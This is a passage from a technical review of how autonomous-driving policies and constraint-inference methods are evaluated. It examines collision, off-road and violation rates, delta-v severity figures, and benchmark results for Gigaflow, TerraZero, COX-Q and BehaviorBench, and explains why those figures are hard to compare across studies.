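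The violation rates in the two papers aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues count runs with a violation. Baert and colleagues count the fraction of time steps in violation, and in evaluation they stop a run at its first breach. Taken literally, this gives a run that breaks the rule at step 50 a violation rate of 2%, and one that breaks it at step 500 a rate of 0.2%. A policy that breaks the rule in every run could therefore have a violation rate of 2% or less.

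In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose how cautious the inferred constraint should be. They suggest thinking of φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge a run safe. Because this fraction is uncertain when demonstrations are limited, the method estimates a distribution for it and uses a value near the low end. At a confidence level of 90%, for example, the true fraction has a 90% probability of exceeding the value used. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, which allows a looser constraint.

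On the HighD tasks, with the confidence level set to 70%, Subramanian and colleagues' method had fewer violations and higher rewards than the four methods from the original benchmark. They also varied the confidence level from 30% to 90% for a simulated walking robot, and higher confidence led to fewer violations but lower rewards. They could check that the inferred constraint was strict enough only because they knew the true one. For a gap between cars inferred from real drivers, the stated confidence would depend on the model's assumptions, including that the demonstrators obeyed the constraint.

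Drivers also differ in their preferences. If cautious drivers keep a gap of 60 metres and impatient ones keep 25, a method that pools them may infer a rule from what is only a preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts the demonstrations into groups with different preferences. It treats a situation as forbidden only if ruling it out makes the demonstrations of every group more likely, so a gap that only the cautious drivers keep would count as a preference. Not all recent work in this field concerns cars. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) shows its results on a quadcopter and a simulated swimmer that have to avoid an unsafe region.

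### Real recordings without a planted rule

Gaurav and colleagues applied constraint inference to simulated tasks and real-world highway driving. They inferred *soft* constraints, which have to hold only on average over many runs, so an occasional breach or noisy measurement doesn't rule a constraint out. But the true constraint isn't known for real drivers, so we can't measure how close an inferred constraint is to it.

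Other researchers use visible failures as labels. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner trained to imitate human drivers, without reinforcement learning. At each moment the planner proposes a set of possible paths. During training, a path gets the label 0 if it leads to a collision, goes off the map or leaves the car stuck. A stationary car counts as stuck only if it has been waiting for some time and could safely move, so waiting at a red light or in a traffic jam isn't an error. The path closest to the one the human took gets the label 1, and the rest get no label. A network learns to predict these labels, and the planner multiplies each path's weight by the prediction, much as φ multiplies exp(r) in the maximum-entropy model.

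The planner was tested in a closed loop on recordings of German intersections without traffic lights (inD) and congested highways (TrafficJams). The collision rate is the share of scenarios that end in a collision, and the off-road rate is the share of trajectories that cross the road boundary.

| Recordings | Failures used as labels | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| inD | none | 29.6% | 0.4% |
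| inD | collision | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| inD | collision, leaving the map | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| inD | collision, leaving the map, stuck | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| TrafficJams | none | 36.9% | 0.3% |
| TrafficJams | collision | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| TrafficJams | collision, leaving the map | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| TrafficJams | collision, leaving the map, stuck | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Learning from collision labels alone reduces the collision rate by six or seven percentage points on both sets. But even the versions that never leave the road collide in about a quarter to a third of scenarios, so here the off-road rate doesn't show how often the driver collides, let alone whether it follows rules that no one has labelled.

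The labels also limit what the planner can learn. A path that follows another car much too closely without touching it gets no label. If the human driver was tailgating, the path closest to the human's gets a 1, and the network learns that tailgating is acceptable. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues call the result a driving constraint, but it is closer to a prediction of collisions and the other two failures.

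Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, report a violation rate of 0.0% for soft constraints learned from real traffic. Their program scores each change from one moment to the next, with low scores for changes similar to those that human drivers in the recordings often make. A score above 0.05 counts as a violation. The planner uses these same scores as a condition when it chooses a path, so a rate close to zero shows that it keeps to the standard the program learned, but not that human drivers follow that standard.

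The comparison methods score just as well. On the first inD recording, all four planners have a rate of 0.00%. On the second, their rates range from 0.00% to 0.08%, and the convex planner that DRIVE relies on is one of the two at 0.08%.

Geng and colleagues also check a rule they wrote themselves, which requires a gap of at least 10 metres to the vehicle in front. They label this row "Collision" in their results tables, but by their definitions it records gaps that are too small, not contacts. In the highD recordings, DRIVE breaks this rule 4.58% of the time and the learned constraint 0.00% of the time. On rounD, a set of recordings from roundabouts, the figures are 4.70% and 0.00%. The learned constraint may be looser because real drivers do come within 10 metres of each other in slow traffic, or because the program failed to learn how much distance they keep. Without a known rule, the data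 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The hand-written rule also has problems. In a separate test on 1,018 pairs of cars from highD, the planner searched for the fastest path that met all the conditions and found none for 161 of the pairs. One reason was that the program measured the 10-metre gap along the length of the road, even between cars in different lanes, and so ruled out overtaking.

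### Violations in runs without a crash

Collision and off-road rates are attractive as *proxy metrics*, quantities that researchers measure because they can't observe the one that matters. The law of total probability shows how little they determine. Let V stand for a run in which the driver breaks a given rule, and E for a run with a collision or off-road event. Then

P(V) = P(V | E) × P(E) + P(V | no E) × P(no E).

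Suppose that 1% of runs contain an event and that the driver broke the rule in every one of them. Write b for the unknown share of violations among the uneventful runs. The formula becomes

P(V) = 0.01 + 0.99 × b.

Because b can be anything from 0 to 1, the true violation rate can be anything from 1% to 100%. Even the lower limit holds only if every event involved a violation. If other drivers caused some of the collisions, or map errors produced some of the off-road events, the true rate could be below 1%. If events occur in only 0.1% of runs, the range widens slightly to 0.1%–100%, so a better score does not narrow down the true rate.

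To narrow the range, one has to know the probability k that a violation leads to an event. If events happen only in runs with a violation, then P(V) = P(E) / k. With events in 1% of runs, the violation rate is 2% if half of violations end in a crash or off the road, and 50% if only one in fifty does. But finding k requires counting the violations that had no consequences, which the proxy was meant to avoid. The value of k may also differ between policies. GACL broke the planted rules less often than the other methods but left the road more often, so using another method's k would have given a badly wrong estimate for GACL.

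A driver could follow a van for 40 minutes at 30 metres per second, always 10 metres behind it. If the van braked hard and both vehicles slowed equally fast, the driver would have to react within a third of a second to avoid hitting it. If the van never brakes hard, the trip can be cut into 266 consecutive nine-second scenes with no collision or off-road event. A driver who ran a series of red lights at empty junctions would have an equally clean record. Time-to-collision, which divides the gap by the speed at which it is closing, doesn't detect the danger of following this closely while both vehicles travel at the same speed, because the gap isn't closing.

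Measuring the gap directly would catch this driver, but only with a suitable threshold. In the same recording, the driver violates a 20-metre minimum for the entire trip but never violates a 5-metre minimum.

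## Benchmark results of agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most driving studies have no planted rule to check against, so they count collisions and departures from the road, which a simulator can detect. The best agents of 2025 and 2026 do very well on these measures, but the results depend heavily on the surrounding traffic. One policy went 17 years between incidents in one test and half an hour between collisions in another.

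### Gigaflow

That policy comes from Gigaflow, a self-play project at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors.

Training uses eight synthetic maps, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. As in the Tartu project modelled on Gigaflow, reward weights vary randomly between road users, so some tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy is not given these settings for nearby road users, so it has to learn not to rely on their behaviour.

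The 17-year result comes from a calmer version of this simulated world. Fifty copies of the policy shared a map. All were set to drive cautiously, and none was as small as a pedestrian. The traffic lights followed CARLA's normal pattern, and the random disturbances to the cars' motion were removed. Each copy made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training, and drove as if vehicles were 10 cm wider on each side. Any collision or departure from the road, however slight, counted as an incident.

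Under these conditions, agents averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. Each test episode lasted ten minutes, so roughly one episode in 920,000 had an incident.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is unfair in both directions. Police never hear about most scraped bumpers, which would count as incidents in Gigaflow. But human drivers have to deal with rain, glare and other people, whereas each Gigaflow car drove among 49 careful copies of itself and received the positions of the nearest 40.

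At such low rates, errors in the simulator also start to matter. During development, the researchers found that very rare bugs caused most of the remaining collisions and off-road events. Many off-road events came from gaps in the mapped road surface, some less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly watched videos of the failures, fixed the bugs and retrained. This is good practice, but it mainly removes false alarms, because if a bug makes the simulator miss a real collision, there is no failure video to watch. Gigaflow does avoid one such error by tracing the path of each car's corners between time steps, which lets it detect brief contact.

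### What caused Gigaflow's collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them, and it beat the best previous score on each.

On CARLA, the policy drove routes of one to three kilometres among rule-based traffic. On Longest6, one of the three sets of routes, it scored 92 out of 100, compared with 83 for a hand-written expert that also received exact positions. Gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic accounted for 33% of all infractions. Pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road accounted for 20%, and imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights for 16%.

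On nuPlan, the surrounding cars followed the centre of their lane under IDM, and pedestrians repeated their recorded paths. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers examined each one and blamed the policy for none:

- Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user that appeared inside the car.
- In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action.
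- In two, another vehicle ran a red light.

Waymax offers the most evidence, with 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each. The policy left the road in 0.43% of the scenes and collided in 187. The researchers attribute 104 of the collisions to IDM cars that made moves no driver could have countered, such as swerving directly into the tested car. Another 78 runs began with the car already in contact with something, usually a pedestrian. The policy caused the remaining five collisions and could have avoided them.

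The Waymax scenes add up to 98 hours of driving. One policy therefore has three very different records:

| What counts | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Any collision in Waymax | 31 minutes |
| Collisions in Waymax that the researchers blame on the policy | 20 hours |
| Any collision or off-road event among cautious copies | 17.5 years |

The first figure mostly measures bad data and odd traffic. The second is more informative, but it rests on only five events and depends on the judgement of the people who built the policy, though they published videos of all the infractions so others can check. The third applies to a world in which everyone drives like the tested car. None of the three estimates how often the policy would crash on a real street, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that such claims would first require transferring the policy from simulation to reality.

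The policy collides less often than replayed human drivers in the same simulator (0.43% of runs against 0.61%) but goes off-road more often (0.43% against 0.32%). Its off-road rate means about 190 runs, roughly 50 more than for the replayed drivers. The paper classifies only the collisions, not the off-road runs. Map errors may explain many of the off-road runs, but the cause of the difference is unknown.

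### Adding half an hour of human driving

Gigaflow needed nine reward terms to produce natural driving. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) used only three: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road. Instead of more terms, they added a small amount of human driving data.

They first trained a network to imitate the human drivers of Waymo's recording cars. Then they trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty that grew as its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. The imitator alone, trained on 30 minutes of data, reached its goal without a collision or off-road event in only 37% of runs. The penalty pulled the new policy towards human habits, while self-play taught it to avoid crashes.

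In the main test, the policy drove one car under log replay in each of 10,000 scenes that it had not encountered in training. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it.

| Human driving used | Any collision | At-fault collision | Off-road | Goal reached with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
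| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data reduced the self-play driver's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A model trained only by imitation, on 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. This is good evidence that a little human data helps a self-play driver avoid causing collisions with recorded human drivers, though not necessarily with live ones.

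But the off-road rate doubled. With 30 minutes of data, the fall in collisions and the rise in off-road events nearly cancel, so the share of runs without any failure hardly changes (96.7% and 96.8%). The driver looks much safer if judged only by at-fault collisions, and worse if judged only by the off-road rate.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. One is that the policy inherited the imitator's mistakes, which would fit the slight fall in the off-road rate as the imitator gets more data. The other is that the human paths themselves sometimes count as off-road. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drives in their simulator, 0.8% counted as off-road, and 1.2% did after they rounded the drivers' movements to the steps available to the policy. A policy that drives more like a human will cross the same misplaced road edges more often, so part of the increase may not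 reflect worse driving.

Speed also affects the comparison. The policy without human data finished its runs in 3.8 seconds on average, while the one with human data took 6.4 seconds. If those averages apply to this test, then with 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell from about 20 to 4 per hour of driving and off-road events rose from about 6 to 8 per hour. The off-road rate per run more than doubles, but the hourly rate rises by only about 40%. Both policies drive to the same destinations, so the rate per kilometre changes about as much as the rate per run.

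The ranking can also change when the same policy drives every car. In that setting, the policy trained without human data left the road in 0.2% of cases and collided in 1.0%. The policy trained with three hours of human data left the road in 0.6% and collided in 0.2%.

### How hard the collisions were

Since a collision rate ignores severity, Cornelisse and colleagues also calculated *delta-v*, a vehicle's change in speed at impact, which is widely used as an indicator of injury risk. For a car of mass m₁ that hits something of mass m₂, their formula is

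delta-v = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (1 + e) × u,

where u is the speed at which the two are closing and e, set to 0.1, is how strongly they bounce apart. If a car moving at 10 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass, each car's speed changes by 5.5 metres per second, or about 12 mph. The simulator has no real masses, so the researchers estimated them from the size of each rectangle.

| | No human data | With human data |
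|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Share with a delta-v above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Share with a delta-v above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Highest delta-v | 14.8 m/s | 7.4 m/s |

Cornelisse and colleagues describe 15 mph as the point above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. Multiplying the share of collisions above that speed by the number of collisions gives about 50 severe crashes without human data and about one with it. Collisions fell by a factor of 3.5 and severe ones by a factor of 40 or more, so the collision rate greatly understates the improvement. If a policy had fewer but faster crashes, its collision rate would fall even though its safety could be getting worse.

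The 2.0% is imprecise because it represents a single crash. It also doesn't match the 62 collisions in the table, since one in 62 is 1.6%. One in 51 is 2.0%, and the other shares in that column also fit 51. The paper's average delta-v of 2.1 metres per second for the policy without human data must also be wrong or come from a different set of collisions, because the shares above each threshold imply an average of at least 2.5. Even so, a fall from nearly a quarter of collisions to one in 51 is too large to be chance.

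Delta-v also seriously understates the severity of collisions with pedestrians, because the study calculates it for the tested car, which barely slows down when it hits a person. With the study's masses of 1,500 kg for a typical car and 75 kg for a pedestrian, a collision at 36 km/h changes the car's speed by 0.5 metres per second and the pedestrian's by 10.5. The crash would count among the mildest in the table, although it could easily be fatal. For collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, it would be sensible to report the delta-v of the person who is hit instead.

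### Training for rare situations

Ordinary traffic rarely includes roadworks, crashed cars or people crossing mid-block, so Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, add them deliberately in TerraZero. They take only the maps from recorded data and fill them with traffic cones, debris, parked and crashed vehicles, pedestrians who may cross anywhere, and cars driven by simple rules. The learning agents share these streets with copies of themselves and train without any human driving data.

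On the nuPlan scenes used for Gigaflow, TerraZero has the higher overall score, 94.2 against 93.8. The two components that matter here point in opposite directions:

| Driver | No at-fault collisions | Stays in the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 99.02 | 99.37 |
| Gigaflow | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 97.90 | 99.46 |
| Replayed human | 85.69 | 99.55 |

These are scores out of 100, and subtracting them from 100 gives approximate failure rates. The at-fault collision rate could be up to twice the result, because collisions with objects lower the score by only half as much as other collisions. TerraZero leads Gigaflow on collisions by about seven scenes out of 1,118, and Gigaflow leads on staying in the drivable area by about four. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the policy's driving style to each benchmark through its reward settings, without retraining it.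 With differences this small, the choice of settings could matter as much as the training method.

The last row shows that a score in the high nineties is weak evidence of human-level safety. The replayed human loses more than 14 points for at-fault collisions, although the recordings are of ordinary drives. This is probably because IDM now controls the other cars, so they no longer move as they did when the human responded to them, and the replayed car runs into them because it cannot adapt. TerraZero easily beats this version of a human driver, but so does every planner in the comparison that can follow a lane and brake properly.

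Wu and colleagues also tested the same policy on InterPlan, which changes nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers. TerraZero scored 70.9 overall on the official set of 80 scenes, ahead of 63.7 for the best earlier planner. On a larger set of 335 scenes, it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 97.3 for staying in the drivable area. Its failure rates are therefore more than four times as high as on ordinary nuPlan scenes, even though it had trained on similar hazards. Its lowest component score was 67.1, for progress, which matters because a car can keep both failure rates low by waiting behind an obstacle instead of getting past it.

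A related TerraZero policy drives all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in Waymo scenes. Its collision rate for vehicles is 0.6%, compared with 3.6% for SPACeR, a self-play method guided by a model of human driving. The off-road rates are closer, at 3.7% and 5.6%. On realism, a score that rewards movements resembling the recorded ones, TerraZero gets 0.740 and SPACeR 0.741, so the score barely reflects the difference in collisions.

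### Driving from camera images

All the policies above receive exact positions. Training a large image-based network by reinforcement learning takes far too many steps. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, avoid this by training a teacher and then a student. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning from exact positions, as in Gigaflow. The student sees simple rendered images in a simulator called Gigapixel and learns to plan the path the teacher would take. The student drives all the vehicles during this stage, so it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, the researchers adapt the part of the network that processes images to real photographs.

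Only the teacher is trained by reinforcement learning, so the student's results are indirect evidence about the method. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real streets as photorealistic scenes, the student scores 38.5 out of 100 overall. A network with the same architecture that learned by copying human drivers scores 35.7. The imitation-trained network does better in the most extreme scenes (32.5 against 21.6), in which other vehicles try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that in these runs it tends to drive fast and sometimes outruns them, whereas the student gives way and gets stuck.

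The collision speeds support this explanation. The imitator hits things at an average of 5.3 metres per second and the student at 2.0. These are speeds at impact, not delta-v, so they can't be compared with the previous study's figures. But kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so for the same car, the imitator's average speed corresponds to about seven times as much energy as the student's. Counting collisions would miss much of this difference, as it would for Cornelisse and colleagues' policies.

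NAVSIM-v2, a partly closed-loop test on real camera images, scores collisions and staying on the road separately. From ordinary starting positions, the student scores 99.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 95.8 for staying in the drivable area. In the second stage, which starts the car in positions human drivers are not normally in, its scores fall to 93.7 and 92.9. The imitator's scores fall further, to 90.2 and 88.4. The student's second-stage failure rates of 6–7% are several times those of the policies given exact positions on nuPlan. The scenes are also harder, so perception errors may account for only part of the gap.

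### Training with a limit on failures

None of these agents had to keep its failure rate below a stated limit. By contrast, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes COX-Q, a method that maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit d. Its test tasks include three heavy-traffic scenarios in the SMARTS driving simulator.

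COX-Q addresses two weaknesses of earlier algorithms that learn from stored experience. First, they tend to underestimate cost, because a policy that selects actions with a high reward and a low predicted cost will favour actions whose cost has been underestimated. COX-Q makes its predictions more pessimistic by discarding the lowest cost estimates. Second, when trying out new actions, they may choose actions for their reward without accounting for danger. COX-Q takes smaller exploratory steps when the predicted cost would exceed the limit. Both corrections depend on reasonable cost predictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is not effectively controlled early in training, when those predictions are unreliable.

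A limit such as d = 0.01 looks like a maximum crash rate of 1%, but it usually isn't one. COX-Q's constraint applies to future costs as seen from the situations the policy visits, and a cost that lies k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If the average cost per step is c, the expected future cost in a long run is

c × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = c / (1 − γ).

The constraint therefore limits the average cost per step to d × (1 − γ). If a crash has a cost of 1, γ is 0.99 and the car makes ten decisions a second, a limit of d = 0.01 allows one crash per 10,000 steps, or about one every 17 minutes. About one in ten runs of 1,000 steps could then contain a crash without breaking the limit.

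The meaning of d also depends on which events count toward it. In one of Li and colleagues' robot tasks, each step above a set speed counts as 1, and the limit is 5 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A robot may therefore exceed that speed in 0.5% of the steps of every episode. If a driving task counted both collisions and leaving the road toward a single limit, a policy could trade one for the other without changing the total. A measured failure rate can be compared with d only after both are converted to the same unit.

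### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main closed-loop results, including those of the self-play agents trained on GPUDrive in 2025. "Runs" means runs in which the policy drives one car. The nuPlan rates are 100 minus the score.

| Test | Unit | Surrounding traffic | Off-road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive agents, 2025 | agents, averaged over scenes | copies | 0.31% | 0.44% |
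| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026, no human data | agents | copies | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| The same, 3 hours of human data | agents | copies | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| The same, no human data | runs | replayed humans | 0.6% | 2.7% (at fault: 2.1%) |
| The same, 3 hours of human data | runs | replayed humans | 1.2% | 1.6% (at fault: 0.6%) |
| Gigaflow, Waymax | runs | IDM on recorded paths | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Gigaflow, nuPlan | runs | IDM on lane centres | 0.3% | at fault: 1.6% |
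| TerraZero, nuPlan | runs | IDM on lane centres | 0.6% | at fault: 1.0% |
| TerraZero, Waymo scenes | vehicles | copies | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Gigaflow, long test | distance per incident | cautious copies | one incident of either kind in 3 million km | (combined) |

The most reliable comparisons are between the policies trained with and without human data, when the surrounding traffic is the same. Those policies share a simulator, a reward and a set of test scenes, so the human data is the main difference between them. The two nuPlan rows share scenes and scoring rules, but their results differ by only a few scenes. Gigaflow's Waymax result can be compared with the result for replayed human driving in the same simulator.

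Comparisons across the other rows are much weaker because the tests differ. The GPUDrive agents and the 2026 policy without human data both drove among copies of themselves in Waymo scenes, and the GPUDrive agents appear to collide less than half as often. But the 2026 study also puts pedestrians and cyclists under the policy's control, and it averages the results differently. TerraZero's off-road rate in Waymo scenes is about nine times Gigaflow's in Waymax, but TerraZero's rate covers all the vehicles in a scene, while Gigaflow's covers only the recording car, whose path is usually the cleanest in the data.

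## What happens when the traffic or the scenes change

Several experiments keep the policy fixed and change only its surroundings. In the largest, the policy causes a collision in fewer than 1% of runs or in more than 20%, depending on who drives the other cars.

### Eight kinds of traffic

That experiment is BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026. The tested driver controls one car in a Waymo scene, and one of eight traffic models controls the other vehicles:

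- IDM cars, here following the centre of their lane.
- Copies of a self-play policy with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.
- SMART, a network that has learned from recordings to predict everyone's next half-second of movement.
- Log replay.
- A second self-play policy with adjustable reward weights, set to drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or as a mixture of the three. These settings make up the last four kinds.

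Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded paths, and there are no traffic lights or stop signs. Each run gets the score

(1 − A) × (1 − O) × G × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring).

A is 1 if the car causes a collision, O is 1 if it leaves the road, and G is 1 if it reaches its goal; otherwise each is 0. The three style terms lie between 0 and 1. Because the score multiplies the outcomes together, a car that waits safely until time runs out scores zero, just like one that crashes.

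The table shows how the self-play policy with the simple reward and PDM, the rule-based planner from the earlier benchmarks, performed in 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play: at fault | Off-road | Goal reached | PDM: at fault | Off-road | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play driver | 0.5 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 30.6 |
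| IDM | 4.0 | 0.4 | 80.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 24.8 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 0.4 | 81.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 31.2 |
| Log replay | 21.2 | 0.8 | 63.7 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 21.2 |
| Aggressive | 3.6 | 1.0 | 79.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 21.3 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Cautious | 5.1 | 2.3 | 69.6 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Mixture | 5.0 | 1.3 | 73.3 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 13.1 |

The self-play driver causes a collision in 5 scenes among its copies and in 40 among IDM cars. These figures seem to come from one of three training runs, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The off-road rate is about ten times as high among cautious drivers as among copies, even though the roads are the same. The paper doesn't explain why, but the car may be trying to squeeze past waiting vehicles.

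Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy has overfitted to the behaviour it encountered in training. Among copies of itself, it can pull out in front of another car that has learned to make room, but an IDM car doesn't react until the two are in the same lane.

Most of the self-play driver's at-fault collisions with IDM cars were probably avoidable, though IDM cars may cause some that no driver could avoid, as they often did in Gigaflow's Waymax test. Among IDM cars, the paper's hybrid planner causes a collision in only 0.8% of runs and still reaches 76.7% of its goals. This planner normally drives by PDM's rules and uses the self-play policy only when every path PDM proposes scores zero. It then simulates the policy's eight most probable actions for one second and picks the best. With log replay, the hybrid's collision rate is 11.5%, so up to half of the self-play driver's 21.2%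 may be due to traffic that cannot react.

More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues saved the policy at intervals during 100 billion steps of self-play and tested each version. Every version had an at-fault rate close to zero when driving among copies of itself, but the rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

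### How the choice of scenes changes the ranking

BehaviorBench has two sets of 1,000 scenes. Random1k is a random sample. Interactive1k, the set in the table, contains the scenes with the highest interactivity scores. The score rises with the number of road users whose recorded paths cross the car's path, the time the car spends within three seconds of a collision, and how much it brakes and steers near others. Crowded scenes and distant goals also raise it. The program halves the score if reaching the goal requires no turn or lane change.

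On Interactive1k, the self-play driver outscores PDM in all eight kinds of traffic, for example by 45.1 to 24.1 among IDM cars. On Random1k, PDM outscores the self-play driver among IDM cars (63.9 to 58.1) and with SMART, log replay and copies of the self-play driver, but loses in the other four kinds of traffic.

PDM's method explains much of this. It assumes that all other road users will keep a constant speed and direction for four seconds. It then generates 15 ways of following its lane at different target speeds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. It cannot change lanes, so a set of scenes chosen partly for turns and lane changes puts it at a disadvantage. Its low score among IDM cars on Interactive1k comes mostly from failing to reach its goals. It reaches only a quarter of them, but it causes fewer than half as many collisions as the self-play driver.

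On Random1k, the self-play driver still arrives more often than PDM (92% against 68%), but its driving is rough. Among IDM cars, it scores about 65 points per successful run, compared with about 94 for PDM.

A high score on Val14, the set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes on which Gigaflow and TerraZero were tested, is weak evidence that a driver can negotiate with others. Most of the scenes are ordinary driving in which a car can do well by staying in its lane and braking for whatever is ahead. PDM, a lane-following planner, scores 92.1. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner of the same name, trained by reinforcement learning on 500 million samples, that scores 90.6 in the same kind of traffic. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025) found that many planners that imitate humans do worse than PDM, and that even perfect knowledge of where other vehicles will go doesn't improve the planners it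 examined.

A self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained on nuPlan maps scored only 67.2 on Val14. On the 80 altered scenes of InterPlan, it scored 42.1 and PDM scored 41.7. With so few scenes this is a tie, though Distelzweig and colleagues say the policy surpasses PDM there.

### Two versions of realistic traffic

If IDM is too simple, a natural remedy is traffic that has learned from human drivers. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART and reran 13 planners. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing random noise. Both tested several of the same drivers on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. Their overall scores, out of 100, are:

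| Driver | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM | 75–76 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59–60 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68–69 | 63 | 76 |

The IDM scores in the two studies differ by no more than a point, so the set-ups are similar. But PDM leads in SMART traffic and comes last of the three planners in diffusion traffic. A likely reason is that Peng and colleagues let only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react, while the rest replay their recordings. This favours the recorded human and planners that imitate humans. Part of any change in score may also come from the scoring method. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some of nuPlan's measures penalize departures from the human's path, however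 good the driving.

Test14-hard consists of scenes chosen because PDM had done badly in them, so PDM's scores there understate how well it handles difficult scenes in general.

CaRL had the highest score in SMART traffic on both Val14 and Test14-hard, and lost only three points on each when SMART replaced IDM. This is evidence that a reinforcement-learning driver can handle traffic it has not trained with. But its score fell from 66 to 29 in ten scenes that required lane changes in dense traffic, though it rose from 38 to 49 in ten scenes with moderate traffic. Ten scenes are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that an average over ordinary scenes can hide a large loss in crowded ones. Across the Val14 tests, Hagedorn and colleagues found that the at-fault collision measure was among those that worsened most, while the drivable-area measure changed comparatively little.

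Driving models can also perform worse without surrounding traffic, although the task should be easier. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found this in closed-loop tests. The models had apparently come to rely on other vehicles as cues for their own driving.

### Goals behind the car

Cornelisse and colleagues changed the task instead of the traffic. They took 13 test scenes with 27 agents and moved each agent's goal behind it, choosing scenes in which the new goals were reachable. In the Waymo recordings, nearly every road user's destination lies ahead. Of about 4.2 million agents in the training data, 0.73% made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse, mostly to pull out of a parking space.

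| Goals | Reached | Collision | Off-road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behind the agent | 53.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 41.7% |

The second row adds up to more than 100% because some agents hit something or left the road and still reached their goal. With about two agents per scene, one agent changes a rate by roughly four percentage points, so the collision rate represents perhaps two or three agents. The fall in goal-reaching is much too large to be sampling error. Most of the agents that failed to reach their goal neither crashed nor left the road, so the collision and off-road rates leave out most of the failures.

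Cornelisse and colleagues then trained the policy further on the same 13 scenes, and within 15 minutes it reached every goal. They describe this as a quick improvement in "unseen scenarios", but by then the policy had trained on those scenes.

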